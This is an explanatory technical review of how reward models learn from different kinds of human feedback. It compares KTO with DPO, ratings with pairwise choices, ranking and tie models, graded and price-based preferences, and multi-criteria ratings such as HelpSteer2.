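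On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a model trained with DPO scored 40.0 and one trained with KTO scored 53.5, or 50.0 when trained on only one answer from each pair. In another test, GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 65% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Using one answer per prompt cut the data by 72% and gave KTO a 63% win rate, but the margins of error were about 4 points. KTO can also work with unbalanced data. On one model, it beat DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers and gave the rest more weight.

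But Ethayarajh and colleagues made these labels from datasets of pairwise choices, by counting each winner as approved and each loser as disapproved. They call this assumption naive. A winner may only be the less bad of two poor answers. So the results show that a formula can work without pairs, but not that people's approvals are as informative as their choices.

The same researchers expect DPO to do better when choices are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, with β at 0.1. By their formula, DPO's best policy still writes B more often than A if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B, which is quite possible with two long answers. KTO moves the policy towards A. The researchers acknowledge that always following the majority conflicts with many ideas of fairness.

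KTO only loosely matches the psychology behind it. Kahneman and Tversky studied gambles with money, where people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but KTO usually worked best when approved answers had the same total weight as rejected ones or slightly more. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to train reasoning models to get facts right.

### Scales that differ and drift

Two annotators can agree on how good every answer is and still give different ratings. If one gives ordinary answers a 4 and the other a 6, and they rate different answers, the reward model partly learns who did the rating. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many grades to use for clips of simulated robots, the people chose between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a grade. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of the answers got more than 4 out of 7, and a large share got a 7, which leaves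 little room to separate good answers from excellent ones.

People's standards also change over time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* cites evidence that people rate behaviour relative to their expectations, so they might rate a clumsy step highly when a robot is a beginner but poorly once it can run. R4 allows for this by starting with several grades for poor behaviour and merging them when better behaviour appears. A pairwise choice avoids the problem if the person applies the same standard to both items.

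On the other hand, a rating requires a person to look at only one item, and it can show that the item is bad. As Kharyal and colleagues point out, someone comparing two poor clips can at best call them equal. Ratings also put answers to different prompts on one scale, so they could show that a chatbot answers questions about soup well and questions about tax badly, which choices within each prompt can't show.

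### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's judgements on each item and checked whether the higher-rated answer was also chosen in the comparison.

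| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Both a tie | 13.3% |
| A winner in one and a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two forms therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but most of those cases involved a tie. When both produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time.

Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if everyone had answered the same kind of question. In a separate check, one worker's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because three combined opinions should be steadier than one, so the form of the question may still matter. But the 59% figure doesn't show that the form alone changes most judgements.

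Two other results suggest that the form of feedback does matter. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, gave both ratings and choices. The two matched on only 42% of 42,000 pairs, though they favored opposite answers on 9%. Differences between people can't explain these mismatches, since the same model gave both kinds of feedback. The researchers also asked people to rate two answers shown side by side. On 58% of pairs, these ratings ordered the answers differently than separate ratings did. Seeing a second answer may change how people rate the first, although noisy ratings could produce the same result.

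Ratings and pairwise choices conflicted more often when the two answers were close in quality. In one case, the people comparing answers liked a dense one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. The next table shows how often people preferred the picked answers to an older OpenAI model's in direct comparisons. It also shows how much higher the win rate was than for unpicked answers under each form of evaluation.

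| Reward model trained on | Win rate, people choosing | Gain, people choosing | Gain, people rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 33.9% | – | – |
| Ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

They conclude that each form of evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same form. The evidence is uneven: the model trained on choices led by about 6 points when evaluated with choices, while the model trained on ratings led by less than 1 point when evaluated with ratings. The model trained on choices also had nearly twice as many labels.

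### Time, effort and agreement

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that approvals are cheaper and faster to collect than choices. This is plausible, because a person reads one answer instead of two. The saving grows if a developer wants to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. With five answers, that takes ten choices but only five ratings.

Bansal and colleagues' costs give a rough idea of how much more choices cost than ratings with an AI judge. They paid GPT-3.5-Turbo's fees of $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 choices, or 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per choice. Much of the difference is because they asked about every pair twice, with the answers in both orders. The human labels cost $1,000 for 4,000 ratings and 2,000 choices. At $18 an hour, that is about half a minute per label on average, but the combined cost doesn't show whether ratings or choices took longer.

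Kharyal and colleagues cite a study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less mentally demanding than choosing, and did better at the task when rating. In Kharyal and colleagues' own study, people put the workload of rating at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the study did not include pairwise choices for comparison. Christiano and colleagues had the impression that people were more consistent when comparing than when rating. Both can be true, since giving a number takes little effort if people don't try to keep it consistent with their earlier ratings.

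Agreement between labellers is hard to compare between ratings and pairwise choices. In Bansal and colleagues' data, one worker's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points. Most of the ratings were 5, 6 or 7, so this difference is larger than it seems on a seven-point scale.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares ratings and pairwise choices with four other kinds of feedback, using simulated feedback for all six. For each task, the researchers trained several expert policies on the true reward and saved copies at different stages of training. They drew 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from these copies, so the data ranged from poor to excellent behaviour.

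| Feedback | What the program supplied | How the reward model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10, based on the clip's true return | Regression |
| Comparison | The better of two clips, leaving out near-ties | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting state | Bradley-Terry, attempt above original clip |
| Demonstration | An expert's clip | Bradley-Terry, expert above random behaviour |
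| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions | Regression |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Bradley-Terry |

The ten tasks were six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving problems. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, froze it, and used it to train a new policy. They repeated this with five separate datasets.

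Some kinds of feedback matched or beat pairwise comparisons in several tasks. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced policies that performed as well as the experts. In other tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, the policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

This result doesn't show that descriptions are a better form of judgement. The descriptions covered groups of single steps rather than clips, so the size of the judged item changed along with the form. Each description also gave the reward model the average true reward for a small region, which is close to giving it the reward function it was supposed to learn, and no person could label 10,000 such groups so precisely.

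The researchers then added random noise to the true returns or rewards, which moved ratings up or down and flipped comparisons, mostly between clips of similar quality. As the noise increased, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

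A learned reward that closely matched the true reward didn't guarantee a good policy. On Ant, the match was close but the policies were poor, while on Humanoid the match was weaker but some policies performed nearly as well as the experts.

Simulation can't settle whether people are better at ratings or choices, because the researchers must decide in advance how many errors each contains. Here they chose comparable noise for both. If real ratings drift during an afternoon and choices don't, the experiment leaves out the main argument for choices. The simulated rater also used the same ten fixed bands for every clip, whereas Kharyal and colleagues' participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. The 2017 test in which comparisons beat exact scores on robot tasks has the same limitation.

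Even so, R4 trained on those participants' ratings did only slightly worse than R4 trained on simulated ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from eight people and two simple tasks. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of 2012–2024 work on preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

### Several kinds of feedback in one reward model

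A developer who has both ratings and choices can train one reward model on both by adding the two losses. This assumes that the ratings and choices share a scale. With Bansal and colleagues' rating formula, a 5 corresponds to a score of 0.69 and a 4 to a score of 0, so Bradley-Terry predicts that 67% of people will choose the answer rated 5. If 90% actually choose it, the choice loss favors a larger gap between the two scores than the rating loss does. The developer could add a setting that rescales one to fit the other, but rescaling can't reconcile pairs where people rate one answer higher and choose the other.

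*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains a separate reward model for each type of feedback and averages their outputs. On HalfCheetah, the average of all six did as well as the best single type. On Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, corrections were the weakest type, and pairs that left them out did better than either type alone. Adding a weak type of feedback can therefore cancel the benefit of combining types.

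Another approach is to convert everything into an order. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, treat a good demonstration as better than anything the policy has done so far, and a failed demonstration as worse. For each item in the order, the model predicts that a person would pick it over all the items below it:

P(pick item i) = e^(score of i) / (e^(score of i) + sum of e^(score) for every item below i)

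When only one item is ranked below, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Approvals would fit too, with every approved clip ranked above every disapproved one, but Brown and colleagues haven't tested that. In tests on four tasks with simulated choices and demonstrations, their method beat the common practice of learning from demonstrations first and choices afterwards. Good demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with choices on a third, and a mixture of everything on the fourth.

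The best mixture may also depend on how much feedback people can give. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many possible reward functions remain after each kind of feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one shows that an action is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can cover any two trajectories, including bad ones that an expert would never demonstrate. This favours starting with a few demonstrations and then asking for comparisons, although the analysis assumes that people make no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

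## Rankings, ties and strength of preference

A pairwise choice records only which of two answers a person prefers. The person may also have a view on how both compare with a third answer, or may think that the two are equally good or that one is far better. Developers can record this by changing the question slightly, but they then have to change the usual formula too.

### Ranking several answers at once

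The standard formula for a ranking is the Plackett-Luce model, which has the same form as the one Brown and colleagues use for mixed feedback. As *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* explains, it treats a ranking as repeated choice: the person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item is

e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the items still left)

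The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities.

Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The person picks A first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 0.73. The probability of the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49.

A developer can also split the ranking into three pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss on each. The model gives A over B a probability of 0.73, A over C 0.88 and B over C 0.73, and the product of the three is 0.47. This is lower because multiplying treats the pairs as independent choices, which can contradict each other in ways a ranking can't. With these scores, about 13% of sets of three independent choices would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

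OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on pairs taken from rankings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer took part in up to eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. The researchers then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. It also reduced computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

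Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but these contain less information than 36 separate choices would, because 19 yes-or-no choices are enough to distinguish all 362,880 possible orders. However, the person reads only nine answers, whereas 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes rankings as more burdensome for annotators than pairwise choices, presumably because annotators have to keep several answers in mind at once.

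Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions that the Starling language models used the full Plackett-Luce formula instead of pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that this formula treats pairs with no answer in common as independent, which is a strong assumption. If a ranking contained several copies of the same two answers, the formula would treat each pair of copies as separate evidence, although a person would surely order them the same way every time.

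### Ties and pairs that people can't compare

A tie is evidence that two scores are close, but an incomparable pair is not evidence about the gap, so it is safest to drop it. Developers can't do this if the labels mix the two cases. The lowest grade in Meta's annotation scheme for its Llama 2 models covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023).

Some developers drop ties as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers before training its reward model. This wastes labels, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties are common when people compare chatbots.

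Splitting the label evenly keeps ties in the data by counting each one as half a win for each answer. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* objects that this violates the model's assumption that every comparison has a winner, but says it can work well for estimating scores.

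Two older models give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. If d is A's score minus B's, then

P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970 Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two winning probabilities. With scores a and b, this gives

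P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + 2ν × e^((a + b)/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × e^((a + b)/2) / (e^a + e^b + 2ν × e^((a + b)/2))

where ν sets how common ties are. In the table, α is 1.1 and ν is 1, so two equally good answers tie half the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use the same settings.

| Model | Equal scores (A wins / tie / B wins) | A leads by 2 (A wins / tie / B wins) |
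|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 50% / 0% / 50% | 88% / 0% / 12% |
| Rao-Kupper | 25% / 50% / 25% | 71% / 25% / 4% |
| Davidson | 25% / 50% / 25% | 53% / 39% / 7% |

When there is a winner, Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry odds, which are 7.4 to 1 for a lead of 2. The Rao-Kupper odds are about 16 to 1, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker answer's wins into ties than of the stronger answer's. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's approach to choices among more than two items.

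Chen and colleagues added both tie models to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they gave ordinary DPO the tied pairs with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, the translations got worse. When they used the tied pairs with either tie model, performance was about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

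The tie models also made the policy better at recognising ties. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, the policy trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of new clear pairs but 33% of new ties, because it strongly favoured one translation even when the two were equally good. The policy trained with the Rao-Kupper model identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties and that it is simpler to count a tie as an even split between the two answers. They trained two small reward models on 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties. Raising the share from zero to 25, 50 or 75% changed accuracy on an outside test by less than two points. Either the ties were useful, or the models didn't need so many clear choices. Ties also made the models much less overconfident.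 When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared ways to handle ties between machine-learning algorithms and found that Davidson's model fitted the data clearly worse than dropping or splitting ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties but lists the lack of human data as a limitation. None of these results involves ties that people declared, so the case for a tie model over an even split is still weak.

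### Asking how much better

Many developers already ask how strongly a person prefers one answer. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) considers this easier than asking for exact values, since a person only has to call a preference strong or weak. Meta's annotators chose the better answer and then marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The reward model learned from these grades through a *margin* in the loss:

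loss = −ln sigmoid(d − m)

Here d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and m is larger for stronger preferences. In one version, m was 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. For a "significantly better" pair, training keeps pushing the two scores apart strongly until d is well above 3.

The margin helped only slightly. According to *Llama 2*, accuracy on new comparisons was 62.5% without a margin and 62.9% with the large one. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the lowest grade. The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which the Llama 2 team thought might disrupt later training. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

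Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe two other ways to use the grades. One multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences count for more. The other uses *soft labels*, which treat a grade as a probability p that the chosen answer is better:

loss = −p × ln sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × ln sigmoid(−d)

Splitting a tie evenly is the same as using a soft label with p = 0.5. The next table shows how strongly each method changes the gap between two scores that already differ by 2. A positive number means the method widens the gap, and a negative number means it narrows it.

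| Method | "Significantly better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss multiplied by 3 or 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Soft label of 95% or 75% | 0.07 | −0.13 |

Only the soft label sets an upper limit on the gap between the two scores. Training stops widening the gap at 1.1 for a 75% label and at 2.9 for a 95% label. The margin and the multiplier never push the scores of a clear pair closer together, even if the person thought one answer was only slightly better.

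Somebody still has to choose the percentages. Liu and colleagues suggest defining them for the annotators, for example by telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. They assume that individual guesses average out to the true share, just as the average guess of visitors to an English fair once came within a pound of an ox's weight. They don't test whether annotators can guess the views of a whole population this well.

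Its experiments used a large reward model in place of people to label preferences. Small reward models were trained on these labels in different formats and then scored on an outside test. The Llama-based model scored 76.7% with two possible answers, 80.2% with a tie option added, and 81.0% with five grades. The Gemma-based model rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with a tie option and gained nothing further from five grades. Most of the benefit therefore came from the middle option. The labels followed the averaging assumption by design, so the gains with real annotators may be smaller.

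### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression to learn how large a gap between two answers' scores each grade represents. The method assumes that a person perceives the true gap plus a random error, and picks the grade whose range contains the result. Training finds the scores and the boundaries between the ranges together.

Suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative boundaries for when B is better. If A leads by 2, the person marks A "much better" when the perceived gap exceeds 3, which has a probability of sigmoid(2 − 3), or 27%. The probability of "better" is 35%, of "slightly better" 20%, of a tie 11%, and of any grade favouring B 8%. With one boundary on each side, this is the Rao-Kupper model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out.

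The researchers trained three language models on two datasets in which people had used seven grades, and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The version with matching boundaries had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, and margins, multipliers or soft labels did best in four of the others. The lead is modest, but the method doesn't require anyone to choose margins by hand.

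Predicting the grades themselves was harder. On 448 new comparisons, the method predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. The best of the older methods reached 16% and 49%, even after the researchers fitted grade boundaries to their scores. Shifting the training labels by one grade hardly changed the accuracy at picking the better answer, because the boundaries moved to compensate.

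Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when the new reward model ranked two answers wrongly, the scores differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry. They take this to mean that the new model's mistakes are less serious. But their method penalises large boundaries, which probably keeps all the scores smaller, so part of the difference may only reflect scale. The number of mistakes also fell, from 433 to 282, and that count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

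### When the more popular option is worse

Suppose option A always gives a result worth 1, while option B gives a result worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. A might be a chatbot's habit of giving safe, vague answers, and B a habit of giving specific ones that are sometimes useless. If people compare one result of each and always pick the better one, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B is worth four times as much on average.

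A Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B. More comparisons won't help, because people would make exactly the same choices if B's good result were worth 2 instead of 10, even though B would then average 0.8 and A would be the right choice.

The same thing happens when people differ in how much they care. Suppose 60 people prefer A by 1 point and 40 prefer B by 9. A wins the vote, although B would make people better off by 3 points on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that exact choice probabilities can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average value, even when there are only two answers. The exception is when the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its lead in value over the other. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability levels off as the lead grows. A lead of 4 gives 98% and a lead of 9 gives 99.99%, so someone who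 prefers an answer by 9 points has hardly more influence than someone who prefers it by 4.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result about a single developer choosing between language models. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but if the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, the first model is far better.

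Their theorem states that no algorithm that uses only better-or-worse comparisons can always find the model the developer likes best. The proof uses two models, where the first gives the better answer to prompt 1 and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must pick the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

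This proves that every such algorithm fails for some developer, but it doesn't show how often. No conflict arises if one model is at least as good on every prompt. But Whitfill and Slocum show that training does involve trade-offs. Of the 100 test examples they followed during a DPO run, 27 ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the average loss fell.

### What choice frequencies can reveal

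The proof assumes that people never make mistakes. If they do, how often they choose each option gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that if one person's choices followed Bradley-Terry and we could observe each comparison many times, the fitted scores would recover that person's values up to an added constant. The computer could then find the best option.

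Whitfill and Slocum point out that most real datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which doesn't reveal how often each option would be chosen. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling the choices on many similar pairs. But those choices usually come from different people, so a frequency near 50% may reflect disagreement rather than weak preferences.

Frequencies also measure how easily people notice a difference, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry therefore gives both improvements about the same value, and repeating the comparisons will not correct this.

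Grades partly share this problem, because both improvements could get the top grade if annotators judge each pair by the standards of its own prompt.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum therefore borrow a method from economics and ask for *willingness to pay*. The annotator picks the better answer and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The reward model then minimises

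(score of better answer − score of worse answer − price)²

If one improvement is worth $5 and another $1, the first should produce a reward gap five times as large. The researchers prove that if every pair of answers to every prompt has a price, the model with the highest average reward is always the developer's favourite. They also adapt the loss to DPO, so a language model can learn directly from prices.

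Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They estimated that pricing a pair took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer, but the time was not measured. Each training example came from one annotator, and a small separate check found about 67% agreement between annotators.

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment directly tested the problem the theorem identifies. Annotators judged three prompts one by one, then chose between two imaginary models that differed only on those prompts. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, and training on plain choices did so 83% of the time. Plain choices were usually good enough, but in the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on plain choices 33%. The researchers had piloted several designs and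 expanded this one because it looked promising, so the advantage of prices may be somewhat overstated.

In the second experiment, a reward model supplied exact value differences in place of prices. The language model trained on these differences gained 50% more reward than one trained only on which answer was better. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the other model did after more than 14,000. The researchers infer that prices would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many labels. But the labels in this experiment had none of the errors that real prices surely have in large numbers.

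The third experiment used the annotators' own labels. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer that people preferred.

| Test pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
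| Preferred answer better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on prices shifted the model's effort from style to substance, as intended, but did not make it right more often overall. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Both models were close to guessing on the first row. The results also depended heavily on β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With a lower β, the model trained on prices scored 65% on all pairs and the model trained on choices scored 50%. With a higher β, both scored 34%.

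The argument for prices also depends on whether people would pay the sums they name, and nobody actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of experiments as evidence that stated and real prices don't differ greatly. They also tried labels that aren't prices, setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking for the values of the others relative to it.

They also assume that utility is linear in money, meaning each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. A student and a banker who care equally about a correct answer may offer very different sums. The researchers adjust for this by dividing each person's prices by how widely those prices vary. This puts everyone on one scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care. That does no harm if the labels are meant to represent one developer's priorities, as in the theorem. For the 60 people who slightly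 prefer A and the 40 who strongly prefer B, it could remove the information the prices were supposed to provide.

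## Separate judgements on separate criteria

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to the question about the seasons. Answer A is entirely accurate but written in long, tangled sentences. Answer B is easy to read but wrongly places Earth closest to the sun in June. If a person picks A, the developer learns that A is better, and if the person also names a price, how much better. Neither label shows that accuracy decided the choice, so a reward model trained on them could just as well learn to give long sentences high scores.

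Separate judgements on accuracy and clarity would resolve this. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a computer can still work out an overall winner from them.

### A score for each quality

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness served as the overall quality rating, and coherence included clarity. At least three people rated each answer. The researchers and their contractor threw out about half the ratings, mostly to raise agreement, and kept 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts.

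The reward model predicts all five ratings. To train a policy, the researchers combined three of them:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They tested the reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. For this test, they also added 0.55 × complexity to the score and subtracted 0.4 × verbosity. Two extra points of verbosity therefore cancel out one point of correctness. The model picked the better answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on overall preferences from the HH-RLHF dataset. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, their answers and how carefully they were labelled.

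Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt, then said which was better and how strongly they preferred it.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Five separate ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Overall choice | 91.5% |
| Overall choice, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7% |
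| Helpfulness rating first, then overall choice with strength | 93.7% |

The five separate ratings did no better than the single rating for helpfulness, even though the researchers chose the weights that scored best on RewardBench itself. Overall choices also contained information that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't justify using separate ratings, but they let a developer see why an answer scored badly and change the weights later without collecting new labels.

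### Changing the weights

The next table scores the two answers about the seasons, first with the HelpSteer2 weights for correctness and coherence and then with equal weights.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Reward with weights of 0.8 and 0.45 | Reward with weights of 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.65 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Answer A leads by 2 points on accuracy and answer B leads by 3 on clarity, so A scores higher overall only if accuracy counts more than 1.5 times as much as clarity. A developer who values accuracy 1.4 times as much as clarity will still train the chatbot to give B, the misleading answer.

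Someone has to choose these weights. The HelpSteer2 weights depend on the judgements of whoever decided which RewardBench answers were better, and for some prompts that was GPT-4. Asking for an overall preference still requires someone to decide which criteria matter most. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to prioritise following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. An annotator who followed this order would pick A however much they disliked reading it.

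A computer can also try to learn a person's weights from their overall choices. Someone who picks A over B reveals that they weight accuracy more than 1.5 times as heavily as clarity, and further choices between mixed pairs narrow the range. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this on 80 people who had judged answers both on separate criteria and overall, using up to eight earlier choices from each person. When one answer was at least as good on every criterion, the weights didn't matter, and the predicted winner was wrong only 0.7% of the time. The learned weights also settled some of the mixed pairs, but were wrong in 16 of 106 cases (15%). Evidently, so few choices don't give a very accurate estimate of the weights. Some people's choices may not fit any fixed set of weights, since they may want accuracy from a medical answer and charm from a birthday poem.

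One response is to set new weights for every prompt. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, repeats the comparisons if they contradict each other too much, and converts them into weights. These weights adapt to the prompt, but they reflect the model's judgement. Another response is to let the user choose what to prioritise. In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) train a single policy to follow prompts that specify which qualities to aim for and how strongly. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to test how well models can follow different targets of this kind, which would be impossible if the dataset contained only overall preferences.

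### Overlapping ratings

Weights are hard to interpret when the ratings rise and fall together. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, where 1 would mean they always move in step. The two weights of 0.65 and 0.8 therefore act almost like a single weight of 1.45 on one judgement, and moving weight from one to the other would change few decisions. For the same reason, overall choices can't show how the weight should be divided between them.

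Verbosity is a better candidate for a separate rating because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity explicitly helps the reward model distinguish length from quality, which reward models trained on choices often mix up.

People also agree less about some qualities than others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in the final dataset was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence. Agreement on coherence may be low partly because the scores varied little, with an average of 3.6 out of 4.

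### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, keep the pairwise choice and add questions about the reasons for it. Their main example is picking mushrooms. A person says which of two mushrooms is better, then which has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and finally describes in words which features mattered. The computer assumes that a mushroom's reward is a weighted sum of rewards for its features, and learns the weights by minimising

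loss = (1 − β) × loss on overall choices + β × loss on feature choices

Both losses use Bradley-Terry. The researchers found that a β of 0.5, which counts them equally, consistently worked best.

The description provides extra data. If a person mentions only colour and shape, the computer infers that the other features made no difference. It can then swap an unmentioned feature, such as smell, between the two mushrooms, keep the person's choice, and add the result as a new comparison. If the mushrooms differ in four unmentioned features, swapping these in every possible combination yields 15 extra comparisons from one answer.

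In simulation, each mushroom had six features, and one, three or all six of them affected the reward. Feature questions and descriptions each helped the computer learn from fewer examples, and using both worked best. The gain was largest when few features mattered, because more features could then be swapped. In a second test, the computer learned preferences between flights from descriptions written by real people. GPT-4 turned sentences such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" into lists of relevant features. The full method again did better than learning from overall choices alone.

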